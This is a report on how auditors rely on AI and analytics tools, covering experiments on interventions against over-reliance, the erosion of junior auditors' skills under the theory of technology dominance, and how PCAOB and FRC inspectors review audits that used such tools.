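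On a real audit, changing an input usually changes the output. An auditor who chooses inputs badly gets a worse estimate and may trust it more because it feels like their own. It would be sensible to limit the auditor's choice to matters the team knows better than the model's designers, such as whether the client has just redesigned a product that used to break.

### Mindset and the threat of inspection

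Auditors sometimes avoid analytics because they expect inspectors to second-guess the evidence. Cao, Duh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Auditors’ Reliance on Data Analytics under Inspection Risk*, tested whether Big Four auditors' beliefs about their own ability change this reaction. The tool was data analytics, not a generative assistant. The researchers varied inspection risk (high or low) and prompted auditors to adopt either a fixed mindset, the belief that ability can't change, or a growth mindset, the belief that it can.

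Auditors with a fixed mindset relied less on analytics when inspection risk was high than when it was low, but those with a growth mindset relied more on analytics when the risk was high. A plausible explanation is that the first group saw a possible inspection as a judgment of their ability, while the second saw it as a reason to master the tool.

This finding concerns how auditors respond to inspection risk, so a growth mindset may not raise reliance on every audit. More reliance also does not necessarily mean better judgment. An auditor is right to rely less on an analytic if inspectors would criticise it because the team never checked its data. The prompt addresses excessive fear of inspectors, but auditors still need another way to tell which analytics they can trust.

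### Threats to auditors' sense of competence

In a survey by Caseware, an audit software company, 88 percent of auditors believed that AI tools risk undermining professional judgment. Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) suggest in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* that some of auditors' resistance to AI is self-protection. Firms keep praising digital skills, which many experienced auditors count among their weakest, so these auditors may discount AI-supported advice to defend the value of the skills they do have.

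Two experiments published in Contemporary Accounting Research tested this. The researchers recruited experienced auditors through major firms in the Netherlands and had them work on paper and in person, according to Gies College of Business. The auditors first ranked their professional skills. Most put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and advanced data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about their strongest skills, an exercise called self-affirmation, and others wrote about their weakest.

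Participants then worked on an audit case that they believed was unrelated. Management had proposed an aggressive discount rate, the rate that converts expected future cash into a value today, and a specialist advised that it was aggressive. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same for all participants, but some auditors read that the specialist had relied heavily on AI and others read that the specialist had relied on it less.

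Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave a specialist's advice less weight when it relied heavily on AI. They also considered the specialist less competent and the advice poorer. Self-affirmed auditors, who had written about their strongest skills, did not discount the advice this way. The second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about what they had noticed on their way to work. Self-affirmed auditors gave AI-reliant advice more weight than this group did.

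The advice was sound and contradicted management, so greater reliance was an improvement in this case: auditors who discounted the advice were more likely to accept an aggressive estimate. The experiments can't show how self-affirmed auditors would respond to bad advice, because nobody received any. Feeling secure might help them examine AI-supported advice on its merits, or it might make them more agreeable to advice of any quality, and either effect would produce the same result when the advice is right.

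Participants were also responding to a human specialist who had used AI. They might react differently to a score on a screen, with no colleague whose competence they could question.

In *Coping with changing skill requirements*, an earlier version of the study, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2025) blame firms' strong emphasis on digital skills for making many experienced auditors feel inadequate. They therefore suggest that firms call AI training "skill building" instead of "upskilling", which can imply that staff lack expertise. The change would cost firms almost nothing, but the experiments tested a writing exercise rather than the new name.

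### A message tested on right and wrong ratings

Some of the audit-process interventions described earlier push auditors to check more: consistent rewards for skepticism, a memo from the colleague who built an inherited test, and a supervisor's warning about too little skepticism. None of the experiments on these interventions measured how well auditors distinguished a tool's right answers from its wrong ones.

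*Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy* (Bonner and Majors, 2025) came closer to doing so, although its experiment involved no AI. In the experiment, 111 staff auditors received current facts about a client and rated 19 risk factors. Some used workpapers already filled in with last year's ratings, while others had blank workpapers and could look up last year's ratings in a separate file. Last year's ratings were wrong for the 14 risks that had changed and still right for the other five.

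Without any intervention, auditors with pre-filled workpapers were less accurate on the changed risks. Bonner and Majors suggest that people keep a default because they assume the firm considers it acceptable, because they expect to regret a mistake less if they made it by doing nothing, and because keeping the default takes less effort. An earlier study found that interventions aimed only at the firm's apparent endorsement did not work.

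Their own intervention was a message designed to address all these reasons. It told auditors that the firm's priority was to get the direction of each change right, and explained why this makes audits more effective and efficient. Once auditors knew that a risk had risen, they therefore did not have to worry about whether to rate it "medium-high" or "high".

The message removed the disadvantage of pre-filled workpapers on the changed risks, where auditors who received it were about as accurate as those with blank workpapers. It did not significantly reduce their accuracy on the unchanged risks. They seem to have corrected more wrong ratings without overturning many right ones, as calibration requires.

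The result is promising for generative assistants, because a pre-filled draft is also a default. But it may not carry over, because last year's ratings are wrong in a predictable way, when something has changed since, while an assistant's errors can be anywhere in a draft.

Errors were also far more common in the experiment than they would be in a useful tool's output. Suppose the message leads auditors to correct 20 percent more of the wrong ratings and to spoil 2 percent more of the right ones. With 14 wrong ratings and five right ones, the average workpaper gains 2.8 correct ratings and loses 0.1. With one wrong rating and 18 right ones, it gains 0.2 and loses 0.36. The message could still be worthwhile in the second case if missed errors were harmful enough. With only five unchanged risks per auditor, the experiment could easily have failed to detect such a small side effect.

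### Deciding before seeing the output

Most methods for reducing over-reliance come from research outside auditing. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-supported fact-checking, separates methods that make people consider the evidence themselves from those that help them understand how reliable a system is. One method of the first kind is to ask people to decide before they see the AI's answer. Researchers call such methods cognitive forcing because they make people think before they can accept an answer.

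Cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance, according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). An auditor who has already estimated a loan-loss allowance at $11 million will notice that the tool's estimate of $14 million is different and have a reason to ask why, but one who sees the tool's estimate first may only look for reasons to accept it.

Huang and colleagues built this step into their proposed system for accounting work, but they do not assume the benefits will carry over. They warn that compulsory checks can take scarce time or become a formality. An auditor whose first estimate is wrong may also become attached to it. The risk is serious for experienced professionals, such as the national security experts who gave advice too little weight in Logg and colleagues' study.

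The evidence on whether auditors benefit from deciding before they see a tool's output is indirect. Holmstrom cites research suggesting that auditors who develop their own estimate rely less on management's, which is encouraging but concerns reliance on management rather than on a tool. In the experiment by Rose and colleagues, senior auditors responded more strongly to contradictory charts if they had seen traditional evidence first, but nobody asked them to commit to an answer. In Ulla and Commerford's second experiment, all participants valued a patent before they saw the software's figure, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first made any difference.

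Whether deciding first is worth the extra time depends on the stakes. In the invented example, suppose each unit of loss is one hour, so rejecting a correct output wastes one hour and following a wrong one wastes ten. Suppose also that deciding first reduces the share of wrong outputs auditors follow from 30 to 10 percent, and the share of correct ones from 60 to 55 percent. The expected loss then falls from 0.66 hours to about 0.51, a saving of nine minutes per output. If writing down a first judgment takes 15 minutes, the firm loses time overall, but it would save time if following a wrong output wasted 20 hours, because the saving would rise to 21 minutes.

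A firm could require auditors to estimate a large allowance themselves before seeing the tool's figure, and skip this step for routine matching. The method also has to change for omission errors, because nobody can rank a million journal entries by hand before opening the tool's list. The closest equivalent is for the team to write its own list of suspicious patterns in advance.

### Explanations and sources

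In research described in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations increased people's trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, even though seeing the reasoning should help an auditor find flaws in it. Clickable sources encouraged people to accept correct suggestions and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones.

*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Extracted covenant terms with a link to the clause meet this condition, but a long argument about whether a borrower will refinance may not.

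Two experiments gave auditors more detail about the work they were asked to rely on. In Commerford and Holman's study, a more detailed memo narrowed the gap between auditors' reliance on human and AI specialists. In Holmstrom's, showing the calculation made no difference overall, with average ratings of 5.44 for auditors who saw it and 5.46 for those who did not. But it raised the average from 4.08 to 5.69 among auditors who were familiar with warranties and whose team had chosen the inputs.

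Neither experiment deliberately introduced an error into the figure, so the results can't rule out that a good explanation would have made auditors just as willing to accept an incorrect figure.

How long a check takes also depends on what the explanation lets auditors do. A link to the right contract clause can shorten the check, while a long rationale takes time to read and may still leave the auditor searching for the contract.

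### Stated confidence

A tool can also show a confidence level for each output, as a number such as 85 percent or a word such as "likely". This directs auditors' attention well only if the confidence levels are accurate, meaning that about 85 percent of the outputs labeled 85 percent are right.

Suppose the tool with 90 percent accuracy marks 80 of 100 outputs as high confidence and 20 as low, and 78 of the 80 are right. Auditors can accept all 80 and redo the other 20 themselves. Assume that redoing an output always gives the right answer and adds one unit of loss, the same as rejecting a correct output. The two wrong outputs they accept add ten units each and the 20 they redo add one each, so the total loss is 40 units, or 0.4 per output.

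If the confidence labels are unrelated to accuracy, the 80 high-confidence outputs will include about eight wrong ones. The loss is then 1.0 per output, the same as following the tool every time, so the auditors' 20 checks bring no net benefit.

Generative assistants make it harder to give auditors a useful measure of confidence. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and Huang and colleagues point out that these probabilities are not the probability that an accounting conclusion is correct. A firm would have to check the model's stated confidence against known answers on tasks like its own before showing it to auditors.

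A general description of a tool is an even weaker guide, because it is the same whether an output is right or wrong. Ulla and Commerford suggest that highlighting one general trait, a tool's ability to adapt, can be useful. Gies College of Business (2025) more cautiously advises firms to be open about a tool's uncertainty and oversight as well as its adaptability.

### Seeded errors

A firm could also plant known errors in the outputs that auditors review and record how many they catch. Unlike the other methods, this directly measures how often auditors follow wrong outputs. It could also keep auditors alert by making checking seem worthwhile. In the million-entry ledger, a junior who reviews 400 random flags finds about three misstatements. With 20 planted misstatements added, the junior finds up to 23 in 420 flags.

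Regularly planting errors in drafts to improve review remains a proposal, without the experimental support that cognitive forcing has. Researchers have planted errors to measure how well people review drafts, but these one-time tests do not show that doing so regularly improves performance. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted errors and overlook real ones that look different.

Estimating a detection rate takes a fairly large number of planted errors. If one auditor catches 14 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 percent. If a group catches 140 of 200, the range narrows to about 63 to 76 percent. At ten minutes each, reviewing 200 planted errors takes about 33 hours. Someone also has to make sure all the errors planted in a live audit are removed before the file closes, so training on a copy of last year's file would be safer.

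### The interventions compared

The table's last column shows whether researchers tested the intervention with wrong outputs as well as right ones.

| Intervention | Error it addresses | Tested with a tool that was wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an input | Discounting a model's sound estimate | Not in the 2021 experiment, where the estimate never changed |
| Growth mindset | Avoiding analytics for fear of inspectors | The reported result is reliance, not accuracy |
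| Self-affirmation | Discounting sound AI-supported advice | No, the advice was always sound |
| Describing a tool as able to learn | Discounting its estimates when uncertainty is high | No planted errors |
| Message about accurate ratings | Keeping a wrong default | Yes, on auditors, but the defaults were last year's ratings |
| Deciding before seeing the output | Accepting a wrong output | Yes, outside auditing |
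| Explanations | Discounting a right output or accepting a wrong one | Yes, outside auditing; no planted errors in the audit experiments |
| Clickable sources | Accepting a wrong output | Yes, outside auditing |
| Stated confidence | Trusting every output equally | No such test on auditors among these studies |
| Seeded errors | Accepting wrong outputs without checking | Wrong outputs are part of the method, but its effect on auditors is untested here |

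## How junior auditors learn skeptical judgment when tools do the routine work

Asking auditors to reach their own answer before they see a tool's output works only if they can reach a sensible one. Auditors have traditionally learned this skill through routine work in their first years, and much of that work is now moving to tools. Juniors who skip that work may never learn to tell when a tool is wrong.

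### What routine work teaches

Suppose a junior matches 60 invoices to orders and delivery notes by hand. The first 33 agree, and the junior learns what a normal sale looks like at this client. The order comes first, a warehouse clerk signs the delivery note, and the invoice follows within a few days. On invoice 34, the sales manager signed the delivery note. The checklist doesn't mention signatures, but the junior notices the difference and asks why. The sales manager replies that the warehouse was short of staff, and the junior writes this down. The sales manager earns commission on the sale, so the senior sends the workpaper back and asks for the customer's own record of receiving the goods.

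Junior auditors learn what counts as good evidence from the workpapers that reviewers return to them. They learn to notice that something is wrong mostly by matching documents themselves, because they see many ordinary ones and have to decide, without a prompt, that one is not ordinary. Typing invoice numbers into a spreadsheet teaches them very little, so a tool can take it over with almost no loss to their training.

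An accountant interviewed for *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) said that matching accounts and verifying figures was not always enjoyable, but that it made her notice her mistakes.

Research on expertise supports this account up to a point. According to *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022), experts know how the parts of a problem relate to one another, so they can recognise a pattern and the response it calls for. Novices tend to remember surface details. From invoice 34, a junior might learn only to check who signed the delivery note. The deeper lesson is to be careful with evidence from someone who gains from the sale. The same care applies to a valuation by a manager whose bonus depends on it. People can learn such patterns just by doing the work, but this becomes less likely as the work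 gets more complex. So even under the old apprenticeship, a junior with an impatient senior could match documents for months without learning the deeper lesson.

### The theory of technology dominance

In 1998 Arnold and Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance to explain why professional firms had largely given up on expert systems that they had welcomed a decade earlier. Dominance means that the system, instead of the person using it, largely determines the decision. The theory begins with the conditions under which people rely on a system at all:

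reliance = f(task expertise, task complexity, familiarity, cognitive congruence)

Among people with low to moderate experience, those with the least experience rely on the system most. More experienced people rely on it more when the task is complex, when they know the system well and when it seems to reason as an expert would, a condition called cognitive congruence. The 1998 version required the system to match how experts work, but the revision by Sutton, Arnold and Holt requires only that the user perceives a match.

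The theory predicts that when the system holds expertise the user lacks, the least expert users run the greatest risk of a poor decision, because they may enter the wrong information and can't tell whether the answer is reasonable. If the user is as expert as the system, relying on it should improve decisions, much as consulting a colleague would. In the long term, continued use should erode users' skills, and widespread use should slow the growth of the profession's knowledge. Sutton and colleagues accept that the prediction about the profession is very hard to test, because it is unclear how anyone would know that a field had stagnated.

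Their revision also explains why novices defer to the system. Novices put their effort into completing the system's steps instead of making the decision, and finishing quickly makes them overestimate what they know. A restrictive system, which leads the user through a fixed sequence, makes this worse. In a 2011 experiment by Seow, the structure of such a system encouraged omission errors among novices assessing a company's internal controls. Those who had to answer a set list of questions missed more of the weaknesses left off the list than those who could write down strengths and weaknesses freely.

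The theory predicts that experienced auditors may forget skills they no longer practise, and that juniors may never learn them. The gap in juniors' skills is harder to detect because there is no earlier performance to compare with.

### What researchers have measured

Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, asked auditors at three major international firms to list the main business risks in an industry they knew, without their firm's software. The software was an audit support system, which guides a team through the firm's method, not an AI tool. Auditors who normally used a system with little built-in support listed more relevant risks. The participants had about six years' experience on average, according to Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2018), in *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling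 Effects?*

The result fits the theory, but Dowling and colleagues call it preliminary evidence from an exploratory study. The firms may have differed in their hiring, training and clients. An auditor used to seeing risks on a screen may list fewer from memory but still recognise them at a real client.

Arnold and colleagues describe a similar comparison of two firms by Stuart and Prawitt in 2012. Auditors from the more formalised firm did as well as those from the other firm on two simple tasks but significantly worse on two complex ones. The similar results on the simple tasks make it less likely that the more formalised firm had weaker staff, although those tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

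Interview studies give similar results. In Dowling and Leech (2014), *A big 4 firm's use of information technology to control the audit*, novices thought they were better auditors than their predecessors because the system made tasks easy to complete, while more experienced colleagues doubted that the novices could manage without it. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) compared the auditors in that study to assembly-line workers. Axelsen (2012), in *Continued use of intelligent decision aids and auditor knowledge*, used software to analyse interviews with 19 senior auditors and found that longer use of an aid and greater dependence on it were associated with less knowledge. Such interviews are useful for identifying a problem, but they measure knowledge poorly.

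### Seven years with software that worked

The study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues gives the most detailed account of how skills disappear. It concerns accountants at a northern European accounting firm, not auditors. In 2008 the firm adopted software that calculated the depreciation of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, and produced the tax reports. The depreciation rules were complicated because the accounting and tax figures could differ and the differences built up over years. The software handled these rules so well that the accountants stopped questioning its reports and often sent them to the tax office unchecked, although they were legally responsible for the contents.

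In 2015 managers decided to replace the software with a general system that lacked these functions. The accountants had to do the work in Excel and found that they did not know how. One had long experience but had forgotten much of how to do the work. Two others had joined the department around the time the software arrived and had never properly learned to handle the difficult cases.

The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people between 2016 and 2020, but only four of those people had lost skills. They described the past from memory, and nobody had tested their skills before or during the seven years. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) earlier reported what appears to be the same case, so the two papers count as one study.

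The accountants said the software was right throughout. Their loss of skill did no visible harm until managers took the software away. An audit team could face the same difficulty while it still has its tool, because it needs those skills when the tool makes a mistake.

### What audit firms say about AI

In *AI Use in Auditing*, a paper for a 2025 conference in Hawaii, Seethamraju and Hecimovic applied the theory to AI tools in audit firms. They interviewed seven audit partners, four auditors and managers, two technology specialists and a leader of a professional body. Most were confident that their firms could prevent skill loss by using AI for narrow tasks, keeping it optional and training staff. One partner thought the skills juniors use for repetitive tasks might become obsolete without harm.

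The interviewees averaged 12 years' experience in audit services, and nearly all held senior or specialist positions, so they could describe their firms' intentions but were poorly placed to report what juniors fail to learn. The researchers did not measure skills or explicitly observe any loss of competence. They say the firms' view may be optimistic and want more data to test it.

The partner who expected some skills to become obsolete also saw a dilemma, because auditors lose experience in whatever work firms give to AI, whether it is manual or requires judgment. A firm can avoid part of this problem by asking whether auditors need a particular skill to tell when the tool is wrong. They probably don't need to be able to add up a column of figures by hand for this, but they do need to be able to compare a contract with a delivery record.

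None of the studies tested the same auditors over several years of using a tool:

| Study | People | What the researchers compared | Same people's skills tested over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dowling and colleagues | Auditors at three firms | Systems with more and less support | No |
| Stuart and Prawitt | Auditors at two firms | More and less formalised methods | No |
| Axelsen | 19 senior auditors | Longer and shorter use, from interviews | No |
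| McCall and colleagues | Management accountants | Computer-based and printed reference material | Yes, over several weeks |
| Rinta-Kahila and colleagues | 16 people, most at one accounting firm | Memories of work with and without the software | No, only repeated interviews |
| Seethamraju and Hecimovic | 14 people, most at audit firms | Views on AI at one point in time | No |

The closest evidence on this question is a 2008 experiment by McCall and colleagues, as described by Sutton and colleagues. Accountants who learned with a computerised knowledge system did better on projects while they had access to it. Several weeks later, without reference material, they remembered less and performed worse than those who had used printed material.

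An audit firm could run a much better study by testing how well each year's recruits find planted errors without a tool when they join, repeating the test every year with new files, and randomly varying how much manual work they do between tests.

### The case that tools help juniors learn

Tools may also give juniors better experience than the old routine did. In the earlier ledger of one million entries, only 100 are misstated. A junior who checks 400 entries at random has about a 4 percent chance of seeing a misstatement. If the junior instead checks 400 entries that the tool flagged, about three will be misstated. Finding that many through random checks would take about 32,000 entries on average, or more than two and a half years of full-time work at ten minutes per entry.

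This is a strong argument for letting juniors investigate flags, but it only gives them practice at finding out why a flagged entry looks odd, not at spotting the 20 misstatements the tool missed. About 397 of the 400 checks also end with an innocent explanation, and Barr-Pulliam and colleagues found that frequent false alarms made auditors less skeptical. A firm could give juniors a mix of flagged and unflagged entries without saying which are which. Juniors would then see more real errors and have to notice them on their own.

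There is also some evidence that structured audit methods let juniors take on judgment tasks earlier. In an experiment by Prawitt (1995), *Staffing Assignments for Judgment Oriented Audit Tasks*, managers at firms with structured methods assigned judgment tasks, and the supervision and review of those tasks, to less experienced auditors than managers at other firms did. When the client's environment became more complex, managers at the structured firms turned to specialists instead of more experienced auditors. Juniors at those firms may therefore have received judgment work sooner but missed the hardest cases. The experiment predates current AI tools and measured who was assigned the work, not how well they did it or what they learned.

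In Seethamraju and Hecimovic's interviews, a manager at a Big Four firm said that AI did tedious tasks more efficiently and gave auditors time to use their judgment elsewhere. Seethamraju and Hecimovic also cite a 2023 study by Samiolo and colleagues, in which auditors' ability to use AI on higher-value tasks depended on their experience with lower-value ones. If so, moving juniors straight to judgment work could leave them unable to do it well.

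Auditors do not yet seem to trust juniors with much AI-assisted judgment. Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust* reports that auditors in Caseware's survey generally trusted first-year staff to use AI only for routine administration, gathering and summarising information, and reviewing data for patterns. They also trusted second- and third-year staff to use it for first drafts and technical research. The article does not give the number of respondents. These limits are understandable, but letting first-year auditors use AI to review data for patterns is risky, because doing that work themselves is how they would otherwise learn to notice odd items.

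*Auditability as Human Capital* (Jayasuriya, 2026) presents a theoretical model, without supporting data, in which generative AI lowers the value to employers of routine procedure and raises the value of judgment that can withstand inspection. Even if the model is right, paying more for judgment does not teach juniors to exercise it. Holmstrom and Peters also predict that handing tasks to an assistant will make auditors less motivated by their work.

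### Training that might preserve the skill

The accounting firm in Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' study tried to protect its staff's knowledge. It appointed one accountant to attend outside courses and teach the others. The software could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely opened the explanations. One recalled losing interest in the training because the software had already dealt with the problem. The accountant who did the teaching left soon after managers decided to drop the software, and the firm lost much of its remaining knowledge. Training and explanations seem to do little for people who never have to perform the task themselves.

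Arnold and colleagues tested whether a better system design could help. They trained 67 novice accounting professionals for three days on six simulated engagements, which were modelled on real ones and became steadily harder. All the trainees used a decision-support system. Some had screens organised the way experts organise the subject, while others had generic screens. The system either showed explanations automatically, at a level suited to the trainee's progress, or provided them on request.

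Both the expert-style screens and the automatic explanations brought the novices' knowledge closer to the way experts organise theirs. The advantage of automatic explanations fits the accounting firm's experience, where explanations on request went mostly unread. But every group in the experiment used a system, so the result can't show whether the improved design teaches as well as doing the task by hand. The result also concerns how trainees organised their knowledge after three days, not whether they would catch a tool's error a year later.

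A firm could have juniors do a task by hand before they use the tool for it. Two studies give this some indirect support. In McCall and colleagues' study, the people who searched through print remembered more. During the recovery at the accounting firm, an accountant said that checking tax figures in Excel was painstaking but made the whole process clearer. Neither study tested manual work followed by a tool. McCall's print group also did worse at first, so a firm should expect slower work from its juniors during this stage.

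Manual work on a live audit may not contain enough errors to learn from. If 2 percent of invoices contain errors, a junior who matches 20 by hand has only a one in three chance of seeing an error. Trainers can plant five errors among 20 invoices in a copy of an old file, including one that no checklist covers, such as an invoice signed by the sales manager. They should leave most invoices correct, because juniors also need to learn what normal looks like. Arnold and colleagues' experiment with simulated engagements suggests that such practice can fit into a few days, though the results do not show that planted errors make juniors better at noticing real ones.

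Seniors could also ask juniors to explain why they overrode a tool. As with a returned workpaper, the junior would have to state what the evidence proves, and the senior could correct the reasoning. The closest support concerns training people to examine their own thinking, and Sutton and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Plumlee, Rixom and Rosman as a precedent for this in a professional setting. That support does not show that explaining overrides makes juniors better at judging a tool.

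The senior should ask about some accepted outputs too, as the IAASB suggests for preset figures. A junior who accepted a correct match just because the tool suggested it needs as much teaching as one who overrode it for a bad reason, but only the override would show up as a mistake.

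## How inspectors judge audits done with these tools

An inspector judges an audit after it is over, mainly from the file, whereas a senior can ask a junior why they accepted a tool's output while both still remember the work.

### From selection to public report

The PCAOB inspects audit firms with at least 100 public company clients every year, and smaller firms at least once every three years. George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, describes the process in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Inspectors review only some of a firm's audits, which the PCAOB chooses largely by risk and partly at random. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) in 2025.

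In the UK, the FRC inspected 116 audits in its 2025/26 cycle, 103 of them at the six largest firms. It selects audits mainly by risk and market impact, but that year it added a sample of lower-risk audits at those six firms. Inspectors concentrate on a few areas of each audit, and the areas they examined most often included revenue and journal testing. The FRC's *AQR Thematic Review* (2020) found that UK firms used analytics most in these two areas, so an inspector is quite likely to come across a tool's output.

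Inspectors mainly judge whether the team had enough suitable evidence for its conclusions. PCAOB inspectors put an audit in Part I.A of the inspection report if they believe the firm lacked that evidence when it issued its opinion. The FRC gives each audit one of four grades, as its *Audit Quality Review* explained in October 2025. A single key finding, such as weak evidence or a poor judgment on an important matter, puts the audit in one of the two lowest grades. Lesser findings alone, however many, leave it at "limited improvements required", which the FRC's headline figure combines with "good". A team can therefore misuse a tool in a minor way without affecting the headline figure.

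An audit can be deficient even when the accounts are correct. Of the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025, only one resulted in a restatement, according to *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) from the Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for the profession. A well-documented audit can also pass inspection even if a tool missed a misstatement that nobody has found.

The PCAOB must publish a report on each inspection. The firm first receives a draft and has 30 days to challenge its findings. Once the board issues the final version, the firm has 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, for a review. The FRC reports privately to the audit partner and the chair of the client's audit committee, and later publishes anonymised findings. Outsiders can learn what evidence was missing, but often not whether a tool was involved.

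### When the file records only that a tool ran

Suppose a tool matches 20,000 invoices to delivery notes and leaves 45 unmatched. The file contains the tool's version number, the time it ran, the 45 exceptions with "reviewed" beside each, and sign-offs by the junior and the manager. Like the 60-invoice workpaper, the file would look the same whether the junior spent two days contacting customers or four minutes ticking boxes.

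In 2020 the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) observed that audit platforms increasingly placed analytics output directly into workpapers, in the firm's usual format. With some kinds of automation, an inspector might be unable to tell from the finished file that a tool had filled in the workpaper. Firms' usage statistics were little help, because they often recorded that a team had access to a tool but not whether the team used the results as evidence.

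Central guidance also means that some of the reasoning is not recorded in the audit file. The FRC noted that a firm can, in practice, transfer most of the burden of complying with auditing standards from individual teams to central specialists. This is efficient, and the specialists probably understand the tool better than any one team.

The FRC's 2020 review had already set out most of the audit-file records described in its 2025 guidance. Each helps an inspector establish something different:

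| On the file | What it helps an inspector establish |
|---|---|
| Name and version of the algorithm, and how to open it after the file is archived | Which tool the team ran |
| Central testing and approval | That the firm had tested the tool |
| Complete and accurate data extraction, and coverage of the whole population | That the tool analysed the right data |
| Why the algorithm suited this company | That someone compared the tool with the client |
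| Whether the output was appropriate, and any further work | That someone questioned the result |
| Review of the run and its output at the time | That someone looked before the audit ended |

Software and central staff can supply the tool's version number, its approval and much of the data trail, but only the audit team can explain why the tool suited the client and whether its output made sense.

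The version number matters most for models that learn. Some firms told the FRC that they kept an algorithm unchanged for a set period, such as one audit season, so that teams knew which version they had used. Without that control, an inspector who reran the model a year later might get a different list of exceptions.

### Criticisms that involve tools

The FRC's October 2025 report covers two inspection cycles at the 12 largest UK firms. It groups findings and good practice under 13 themes, none of which is analytics or AI. Its overview attributes no key findings to an auditor's tool and presents analytics as good practice. Analytics and other analytical procedures together make up 29 percent of the good practice on revenue, the largest share of any category.

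Misuse may be more common than this suggests. The audits had year-ends no later than May 2024, so the report covers little use of newer generative and agentic tools. The FRC also groups findings by accounting subject. If a team accepted a model's loan-loss figure without challenge, the FRC would probably report insufficient evidence for the allowance without mentioning the model.

The FRC's 2020 review was much more direct in its criticism, finding that on a small number of revenue audits "the specific circumstances of the audited entity were not appropriate for the tool used". One firm required analytics on revenue unless the team formally justified an exception, and two others actively encouraged them. Under such a rule, a team may never have to explain why it used the tool. The FRC called the misuse an almost inevitable result of the push to adopt analytics, and none of these audits was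 graded unsatisfactory because of the misuse. Anecdotal evidence suggested that firms were starting to pull back.

Inspectors have criticised untested data more often, usually without saying whether a tool was involved. Ho and Flook report that one of the two most common kinds of deficiency in the 2025 inspections of BDO and Grant Thornton concerned testing the data or reports that auditors used in substantive tests, which check the amounts in the accounts directly. In the UK, the FRC found "no evidence of testing the accuracy of the calculation using the data inputs" in an audit of rebates or deferred revenue. ICAS's *FRC Annual Review of Audit Quality* also lists data analytics and data inputs among the problems the FRC found in revenue audits.

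In its overview, the FRC criticises "inadequate journal entry testing and insufficient procedures over material consolidation and elimination journals". Consolidation journals combine the accounts of companies in a group, and elimination journals remove transactions between them. A tool that scores only the subsidiaries' ledgers could miss both. The overview does not explain how the criticised teams chose which entries to test, but the FRC praises teams that used analytics with risk criteria tailored to the client.

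In its 2020 review, the FRC says that auditors need not test every outlier but must give a reasoned explanation of how they treated the outliers. Marking the 45 exceptions "reviewed" would not meet that expectation. The FRC has not published a count of the audits that fell short of it.

Published cases in which a team treated a tool's output as its conclusion are also hard to find. The FRC's 2026 annual review lists the common causes firms identified for weak challenge of management. They include reliance on the previous year's work, confirmation bias and too little attention to routine areas, but not overreliance on tools. Tools may seldom cause the problem, but a firm that stops its analysis at "insufficient challenge" would not discover that the auditor had relied on a tool's reassuring score.

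### When inspections discourage good tools

Inspectors are much more likely to criticise a team for using a tool badly than for leaving a good tool unused. The FRC accepted in 2020 that auditors can do a high-quality audit without automated tools. A partner who fears inspection may therefore prefer a manual sample to an analytic that would give better evidence. The mindset experiment described earlier found this kind of avoidance among auditors who believed ability can't change.

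The six firms in the 2020 review found the auditing standards challenging. Some said the standards held back investment, and others struggled to show that their chosen tools complied. Audit firms in the US have made similar complaints. Grant Thornton, for example, asked the PCAOB to reduce uncertainty by giving clear guidance on auditors' use of AI.

The SEC's chief accountant, Hohl, wants inspections to put less pressure on individual teams. In December 2025 he said there was "a lot of stress in the environment for teams who get inspected", according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC chief accountant unveils ambitious agenda for audit oversight standard setting*. He suggested that the PCAOB focus more on quality management systems, which would shift accountability toward the firms' leaders.

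Such a change could make auditors more willing to use sound tools. It would also suit risks that a firm controls centrally, such as whether specialists tested a model. But inspectors would still need to read individual files to see how teams applied the model.

### The acting chair's warning and the plans for 2026

George Botic, then acting chair of the PCAOB, put AI at the top of the profession's opportunities and challenges in a speech on 9 December 2025, *Like a Sentinel Standing Watch, the Financial Statement Auditor Is Indispensable*. He said that AI can improve risk assessment by analysing entire populations, but that it "may also threaten auditors' professional skepticism and judgment". He warned against trusting the outputs of agentic AI too much, and said that junior auditors would need new ways to acquire skepticism and judgment. He was speaking for himself, not for the board.

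The research he cited is only indirect evidence about auditors who use today's AI assistants. One source was an MIT study of people writing essays with a language model. To support the warning about agentic AI, he cited a 2023 paper on automation bias in auditing blockchain.

Botic also gave auditors five things to concentrate on before year-end work began, and the use of AI was not among them. Two of the five would still help an auditor challenge a tool. One is enough time to finish the work, since an auditor who has ten minutes to clear 45 exceptions can't act on a warning about overreliance. The other is confidence that the firm will support anyone who raises a concern.

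The speech did not set inspection priorities for 2026. A month earlier, Botic had told a PCAOB advisory group that the regulator could not "wait and see" on AI, as CAQ (2025) reported. His successor, Demetrios Logothetis, said in April 2026 that modernising inspections was the "No. 1 priority", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He wants inspectors to use firms' own assessments to identify risky clients and areas of the accounts, which he said could mean inspecting more audits.

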